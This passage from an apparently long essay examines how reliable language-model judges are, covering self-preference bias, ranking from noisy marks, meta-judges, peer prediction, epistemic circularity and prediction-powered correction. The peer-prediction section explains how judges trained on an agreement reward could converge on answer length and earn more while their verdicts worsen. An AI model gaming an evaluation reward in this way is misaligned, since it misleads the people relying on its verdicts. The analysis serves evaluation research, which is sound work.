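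Dussert also proposes a panel of judges to check whether AI systems comply with European regulations. If the judges disagree by more than a set amount, a person decides; otherwise, the system treats their verdict as reliable. The evidence that agreement makes a verdict reliable is weak. Four small models, tested separately on 49 cases, agreed with the human annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time. Four independent yes-or-no judges that were each right 60% of the time would be unanimous on only about 16% of items, and wrong on one in six of those. Dussert leaves it to future work to test whether disagreement identifies the difficult cases.

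#### Judges that favour their own outputs

A judge may overrate its own answers or those of a closely related model. Dussert cites a study by Xu and colleagues (2025) of job applications in 24 occupations, in which language models favoured applications written by models from their own family, regardless of quality. The reported bias ranged from 67% to 82% and was highest for GPT-4o.

To tell whether a judge is biased toward its own work, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge. Counting how often it prefers its own answers isn't enough, because a judge that chooses its own answer in 70% of comparisons may have written the better answer in 70% of them.

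Self-preference can come from a false belief that affects both the answer and the verdict. But a judge could also recognise and prefer its own style without any false belief about the subject. Hiding which model wrote each answer won't prevent this if the style is still visible.

### Ranking models without knowing their scores

Developers often want to know only which of two models is better, and this can be easier to learn than how accurate either of them is. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) ask when judges' marks alone are enough to recover the true ranking. For answers marked only right or wrong, one judge can be enough if it has the same error rates for every model and is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one.

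Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Model A is right 70% of the time and model B 60%. The judge passes $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 72\%$ of A's answers and $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 66\%$ of B's. Both figures are higher than the models' true accuracy, but they rank the models correctly, as they would with any other error rates that met the two conditions. This result doesn't require different judges to make independent errors, because it uses only one judge.

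Self-preference violates the first condition. If B is the judge's own model and the judge passes 60% of B's wrong answers, B's pass rate rises to 78% and B moves ahead of A. Vossler and colleagues therefore also prove that the ranking can be recovered with at least two judges and four models if each judge treats all models other than itself alike. When they apply their method, they also stop each judge from marking other models in its own family.

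With three or more possible marks, even unlimited data may not determine how the models rank. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 3. We don't know whether the marks are accurate or the judge is harsh and gives a 1 to a fifth of the answers that deserve a 2.

| Model | Marks of 1, 2 and 3 | True average if the marks are accurate | True average if the judge is harsh |
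|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 80, 0 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| B | 37, 40, 23 | 1.86 | 1.96 |

If the judge is harsh, all of A's answers deserved a 2, and A is better. If the marks are accurate, B is better. In both cases the judge treats the two models alike and gives lower marks to worse answers, so we can't tell from these conditions which case we are in. A larger difference between the models' marks could show which model is better, because no plausible kind of harshness would reverse it.

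Vossler and colleagues recommend stating assumptions about the judge as probabilities and checking how much the ranking changes under different assumptions. In their tests, this gave more accurate rankings and more realistic estimates of uncertainty. The method still requires outside information about the judge, but it shows how much the ranking depends on that information.

### Judges of judges

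A developer can have one model assess another model's verdict, instead of comparing two judges' verdicts on the same answer. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys systems of this kind. The second model, called a meta-judge, usually receives the task, the answer, and the first judge's verdict with its reasons. It may score the verdict, choose the best of several verdicts, or write a new one. DeepSeek's meta-verifier for proofs is an example of a meta-judge.

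A meta-judge's usefulness depends on what happens to the verdicts it rejects. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts, of which 800 are right, and a meta-judge correctly assesses 80% of the right verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones. It rejects 160 of the 200 wrong verdicts, but also 160 of the 800 right ones. Reversing every rejected verdict corrects 160 errors and introduces 160 new ones, so accuracy stays at 80%. A meta-judge that can overrule the judge is in effect the final judge, so it improves accuracy only if it is more accurate than the first judge.

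If we discard the rejected verdicts instead, 640 of the remaining 680 (94%) are right. This is an improvement, but it leaves 320 answers without a verdict. The improvement also depends on the meta-judge catching the judge's errors. If the meta-judge misses 120 of the 200 errors rather than 40, the remaining verdicts will be much less reliable.

Silva and colleagues describe a study in which Li and others (2025) used several models to score verdicts and kept only those above a threshold. Li and others reported a precision gain of more than 15% on JudgeBench, a test for judges. This fits the second case, since precision counts only the verdicts that the system keeps.

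Wu and others (2025) used one model as the writer of answers, the judge and the meta-judge, and trained it on the results. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. A language model also picks the winners on AlpacaEval 2, so part of the gain may come from learning what language models prefer. Ma and others (2025) looked at bias directly and found only a modest improvement in one kind, the tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt.

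The best reason to add a meta-judge is that its task may be easier than the judge's, as it was for DeepSeek's proofs. But a verdict that one essay is "more insightful" than another is less specific than a reported flaw in a proof, so the meta-judge will probably have to compare the essays itself. The unsolved problems that Silva and colleagues list include biases that models share.

### Rewarding judges for matching one another

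Peer prediction is a group of methods from economics for collecting people's reports of what they have observed when nobody can check those reports. A reviewer paid a fixed amount per review could skip the reading and still be paid. Peer prediction instead pays each reviewer according to how well their report matches or predicts another reviewer's.

Rewarding judges whenever they agree would reward two judges who always say "correct". One version of peer prediction avoids this by taking the rate at which the judges agree on the same item and subtracting the rate at which they agree on different items. Suppose half of the answers are right, half are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. The table gives the reward, in percentage points, when both judges use the same method.

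| How both judges decide | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly, with 80% accuracy and independent errors | 68% | 50% | 18 |
| Always "correct" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| By tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| "Correct" if the answer is long | 100% | 50% | 50 |

Honest judging earns a higher reward than always saying "correct" or answering at random. But judging by length earns an even higher reward, because both judges can measure length perfectly, while each is sometimes wrong about whether an answer is right. The method therefore has to assume that the judges won't coordinate on something easier to observe than the truth.

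This may be reasonable for reviewers who never meet and have no reason to expect each other to use length, but it is less reasonable for learned judges if the payment becomes a training reward. If two models trained to maximise the payment already slightly prefer long answers, their verdicts will match more often when they follow length. Training will then strengthen the preference without any coordination between the models, much as training on majority votes strengthens a shared bias. The payment would rise as the verdicts got worse, and only testing the judges on items with known answers would reveal this.

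## Showing that a judge is reliable

Testing a judge can reveal its errors only if somebody knows the correct answers to the test items. A judge can be reliable before anyone has tested it, but a hospital that wants to use one needs a reason to believe it is reliable. Philosophers have doubted since antiquity that anyone can give such a reason without arguing in a circle.

### The problem of the criterion

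Sextus Empiricus, a Greek philosopher who wrote around AD 200, recorded the arguments of the Pyrrhonists, a school of sceptics. People disagree about almost everything, the Pyrrhonists observed, so they need a criterion that separates true beliefs from false ones. But people also disagree about the criterion, and to choose the right one they would already have to know which beliefs are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* turns this into two claims:

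1. We can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that the source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

If both claims are true, nobody can know anything from any source. Checking the first source against a second doesn't help, because claim 1 applies to the second source too, and eventually we run out of sources and return to one we have already used. The same argument applies to a learned judge if we replace "belief" with "verdict", and to any second judge used to test it.

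The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the problem in the twentieth century. He observed that some people start with particular things they think they know and work out a criterion from them, while others start with a criterion and apply it to cases. He preferred to start with cases, but admitted that this assumes an answer to the sceptic's question. Anyone who tests a judge on labelled examples also starts with cases.

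### A gauge that confirms its own readings

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines the circle for sense perception. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. I can check by looking, but then I rely on perception too. Using a camera doesn't avoid this, since somebody has to look at the photograph. If I collect many such beliefs, find that 97% were true, and conclude that perception is reliable, the conclusion isn't among my premises. But I'm not justified in believing those premises unless perception is reliable. Alston calls this epistemic circularity, and he calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises from that source.

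The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave a simpler example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a very reliable fuel gauge, though she has no evidence that it is reliable. When it reads "F", she believes that the tank is full, and she notes that the gauge read "F" and the tank was full. After many such notes, all of them true, she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Vogel calls this bootstrapping, and nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge.

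A developer would repeat Roxanne's mistake by letting a judge mark 500 answers, saving the verdicts as an answer key, and scoring the judge against the key. The judge would get 100%, however bad it was. If the developer ran the judge a second time to produce the key, the score would measure the judge's consistency. A judge that chose "correct" or "incorrect" at random would match its own key only about half the time. But a judge that always accepted the same wrong name for the winner of the Rosenblatt Award would match its key on that question every time. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a similar point about eyesight, which would produce many contradictions if its errors were random but far fewer if they were systematic.

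Real evaluations can come fairly close to this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of computer code on 54 sets of files. Human experts scored 15 sets, and a model from the same family as the judges, calibrated on those scores, labelled the other 39. The human scores keep this from being pure bootstrapping, but on those 39 sets, agreement with the labels could reflect errors that the whole family shares. The paper itself calls this a real weakness.

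#### Knowing without having proved it

One reply to the sceptic rejects claim 1. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can show that the process is reliable. A child can know that a cat is on the mat without any theory of eyesight. Likewise, someone who believes a reliable grader's verdict on "Michio Sugeno" can know that the verdict is correct, even if nobody has tested the grader.

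Alston defends this view against people who think justification requires more. Suppose that seeing a tree doesn't justify my belief in the tree unless I am also justified in believing that sight is reliable. Then we can ask whether I also need a justified belief that sight together with this second belief is reliable. The demand either continues forever or stops at an arbitrary point, and Alston asks why, if it can stop somewhere, it can't stop at the start.

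A drawback of reliabilism is that Roxanne's reasoning seems to succeed. Her gauge is reliable, so each of her notes is justified, and so is her conclusion. The philosopher Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that any theory, not just reliabilism, makes it too easy to know that a source is reliable if it allows us to gain knowledge from the source before we know that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several solutions, including the idea that we are entitled to trust our faculties without evidence, and finds none fully satisfactory.

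The reliabilist reply doesn't help people find out whether a judge is reliable, which is what matters most when they have to choose one. Suppose one judge is right 98% of the time and another 60%, and both repeat their verdicts consistently. Each gets a perfect score when tested against its own verdicts. Reliabilism implies that the first judge's users have justified beliefs and the second's don't, but neither group can learn from its test which judge it has. Alston concedes that a crystal-ball gazer could construct the same kind of argument. He also grants that a circular argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts the source, because that person will doubt the premises too. If users learn that their judge favours long answers, more verdicts from the same judge can't restore their confidence.

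But a learned judge is not a basic source in Alston's sense. Everything we learn about goldfinches depends at some point on somebody's senses, whereas we can find out who received an award without asking a language model. People who check a judge this way still rely on their eyes, their memories and other people's records. A sceptic could object to all of these, but the hospital already relies on them for its other work.

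### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

Outside labels are expensive, so evaluators often have people check a small random sample and let the judge mark everything else. The small sample shows how far the judge's marks are off on average, and the evaluator corrects the rest by that amount. The best-known version is prediction-powered inference:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

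Here $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong), $s$ is the human mark, $N$ is the number of answers that only the judge has marked, and $n$ is the number that both have marked.

Suppose a model answers 10,200 questions. The judge passes 78% of the 10,000 answers that people don't check. On the other 200, people accept 148 answers (74%) and the judge passes 164 (82%), because it passes 24 wrong answers and rejects 8 right ones. The judge's pass rate is therefore 8 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 78 − 8 = 70%. This is lower than the 74% that people found because the judge passed more of the 200 answers (82%) than of the rest (78%), which suggests that the 200 questions were slightly easier.

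The judge is right on 84% of the sample but adds little precision to the estimate. A refined version of the method gives the judge's marks only as much weight as they warrant, which here puts the estimate at about 71.5%. That estimate is about as precise as one from 285 human labels without a judge, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add about as much precision as 85 more human labels would.

#### A limit of two

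Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that this is a general problem. Let $b$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $A$ the share of the judge's marks that are right, and $\rho$ the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. They show that no unbiased method can make $n$ labels worth more than $n/(1-\rho^2)$, and that

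$$0.5 \leq A \leq b \quad \Rightarrow \quad \rho^2 \leq 0.5$$

If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the correction can at best halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts the judge gives.

Suppose, for example, that a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge also marks 90 of the 100 correctly. If all ten of the judge's errors are wrong answers that it passed, it has passed everything, and its marks give no information about which answers are wrong. If all ten are right answers that it rejected, it has rejected 20 answers, half of them wrongly. These marks are much more useful, but each label is still worth at most 1.8. As the model improves, its errors become rarer and the judge's own errors hide them more easily.

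Without correction, a judge can rank models backwards. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and we use its answers as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets those 80 and 15 more. Each extra right answer counts as a mistake, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. In a less extreme case, Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to grade ten leading models on a multiple-choice test. The resulting ranking was far from the correct one.

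In most of the experiments, the gain stayed below 2 even when the judge was stronger than the model it judged. With right-or-wrong marks, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama2-7B. The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any model as long as judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20. This could happen with factoring, or any other task where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

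#### Bounds on the judge's errors

The limit assumes that the evaluator has to learn the judge's error rates from the same small sample. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show how much difference prior knowledge of those rates would make. They write the share of outputs that a judge flags as failures as

$$\text{flagged} = F + (T - F)\,\theta$$

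where $\theta$ is the model's true failure rate, $T$ is the share of failures that the judge catches, and $F$ is the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. Suppose a judge flags 14% of outputs and catches 90% of failures. If we know nothing about $F$, the failure rate could be anything from 0 to about 16%. If we know that $F$ is between 4% and 6%, the failure rate must be between about 9.5% and 11.6%.

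If we knew both error rates exactly, the factor of two would no longer apply. By their formula, the 200 labels in the example would then be worth more than 3,000. But nobody knows the rates exactly, and rates measured on an older model may not hold for a new one. Shen and colleagues therefore use the human-labelled sample to set a range for each rate, then find the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Setting separate ranges for outputs on which the judge was more and less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

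These gains are modest, and if a range excludes the true rate, the estimate will be wrong no matter how much data is added. The ranges come from the human labels, so the method makes better use of the outside standard but still depends on it.

### When the evidence expires

A test of a judge applies only to the exact setup tested. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) count the model, its instructions, its settings and the software that reads its output as parts of the judge, so changing any of them creates a new judge. In one of their tests, a Qwen2.5 model picked the better answer in 82.4% of 102 pairs, but in only 58.8% when given stricter instructions.

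They also gave the judge pairs of identical answers, a test that needs no labels because neither answer can be better. With both sets of instructions, it correctly preferred neither answer in every pair. So a judge can pass this test and still often fail to recognise a better answer. Averages can also hide failures, as when another judge met the researchers' overall thresholds on 485 items but, with the strict instructions, chose the better answer in only 58 of the 154 pairs that tested precise instruction-following.

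Even if the judge stays the same, its use may change the systems it evaluates. For example, the developer of a search engine can reorder its results with the same language model that judges how relevant they are to a query. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, simulated this with a judge called Umbrela. They reordered the results of existing systems by Umbrela's scores and then evaluated them with Umbrela. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human judgments of the same documents. Among the top 60 systems, Umbrela and the human judges disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs.

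Dietz describes how this could happen across a whole field in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*. Researchers show that a judge agrees with people about the current systems. Developers then build the judge into new systems, which do improve by human standards. But the earlier test covered systems that didn't contain the judge, and the new scores partly measure how closely a system copies the judge. In an extreme case, if we define the relevant documents as the first 20 results from an old keyword-matching method, that method gets a perfect score.

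Using several judges, or hiding which one does the scoring, protects only temporarily, because developers can build those judges into their systems too. Dietz concludes that people must judge each new round of systems afresh, since developers can't install human judgment as a component. This is true of judgments people haven't made yet, but a system trained on past human judgments may have learned people's predictable mistakes, as a reward model can, and new human labels don't protect against those mistakes.

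### When the labels are uncertain

Human labels also need evidence that they are reliable. The usual method is to have several people label each item and take the majority. This works well when people disagree because some of them made mistakes, but badly when the question has more than one acceptable answer. For example, two careful readers might both think that a sarcastic comment could reasonably be called rude or not rude. If the form allows only one answer, they may choose different labels even though they agree.

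Guerdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that making people choose one label when more than one could be right affects which judge an evaluator selects, and what the evaluator then concludes about the systems the judge scores. Suppose people had to choose one label for each of 100 comments. For 60 comments only one label is right, and for the other 40 either of two labels could be right.

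| | Right on the 60 clear comments | Matches the label on the 40 unclear ones | Score if one label counts | Score if any acceptable label counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 54 | 20 | 74% | 94% |
| Judge B | 48 | 32 | 80% | 88% |

Judge A makes half as many real mistakes as Judge B, but B scores higher if only the recorded label counts, because it is better at predicting which of two acceptable labels people happened to choose. One remedy is to ask people for every label they would accept. They don't have to agree, but someone still has to decide what to do when one person accepts a label that another rejects.

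A single grader can also disagree with herself over time. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) describe a tool they built to help people write automatic checks for language-model outputs. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out what their criteria were, which the researchers call criteria drift. Suppose someone grades summaries of product pages by whether they mention the price. The thirtieth summary gives the right number in the wrong currency, so she adds a rule about currencies. Some of her first 29 grades may now be wrong by her own standard, and the score of any judge she tested against them may be wrong too.

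This is close to the Pyrrhonists' circle, since she needs the criterion to judge the cases and the cases to find the criterion. In practice, she can use each to correct the other, regrade the first 29 summaries and continue. But some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs people saw, so a different set of summaries might have led her to different rules. Grading every summary in the pile doesn't rule this out.

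### Learning when no feedback is final

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, treats this situation as normal in his research agenda *Learning Normativity* (2020). He asks how a machine could learn correct behaviour if any piece of feedback might be wrong. His main example is language. Children learn English from people who make mistakes, and they learn to recognise some of those mistakes. Nobody can teach them all the rules, because linguists are still working those rules out. What people say and what they call correct when asked are both good evidence of correct usage, but neither is infallible.

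Demski wants a machine to treat all human feedback this way. If a judge learns from human labels and people point out that one labeller favours long answers, the judge should give that labeller's preferences less weight. But this new rule could be wrong, and so could the judge's method of learning such rules, so people should be able to correct both. They should also be able to object to the reasoning behind a correct verdict, for example if the judge accepted a true answer only because it was long.

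This creates an endless series of levels, and people can't give feedback on all of them. Demski's follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, argues that we have no perfect training objective at any level, and that what the machine learns at one level must therefore carry over to others. For example, a preference for simple explanations might be useful at every level.

Demski sketched a design in which one procedure chooses the machine's outputs, the values it uses to rank them, and how much it trusts those values. The procedure is applied to its own results until another round would make no difference. It could settle in many different states, some of them harmful, depending on its starting point. Human feedback changes the machine's beliefs about the right starting point. Demski found two serious faults in this design. First, a fixed rule converts each piece of feedback into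 a change, so nothing the machine learns about interpreting people can improve that rule. Second, a bad starting point could corrupt later rounds and then disappear, leaving nothing in the final state for people to object to.

The agenda therefore mostly accepts the regress rather than answering it. It replaces the search for a level that needs no further support with a weaker requirement, that people can correct each level when they notice a mistake. That is a reasonable aim, and people who maintain answer keys already work this way when they revise a reference they find to be wrong. But a developer could then show the hospital only that the judge responds to corrections, which isn't evidence that the corrections lead it to the right verdicts. Two such judges with different starting points could receive the same corrections and still disagree about a new patient's scan, and the hospital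 would have to find out what was wrong with the patient to learn which judge to trust.
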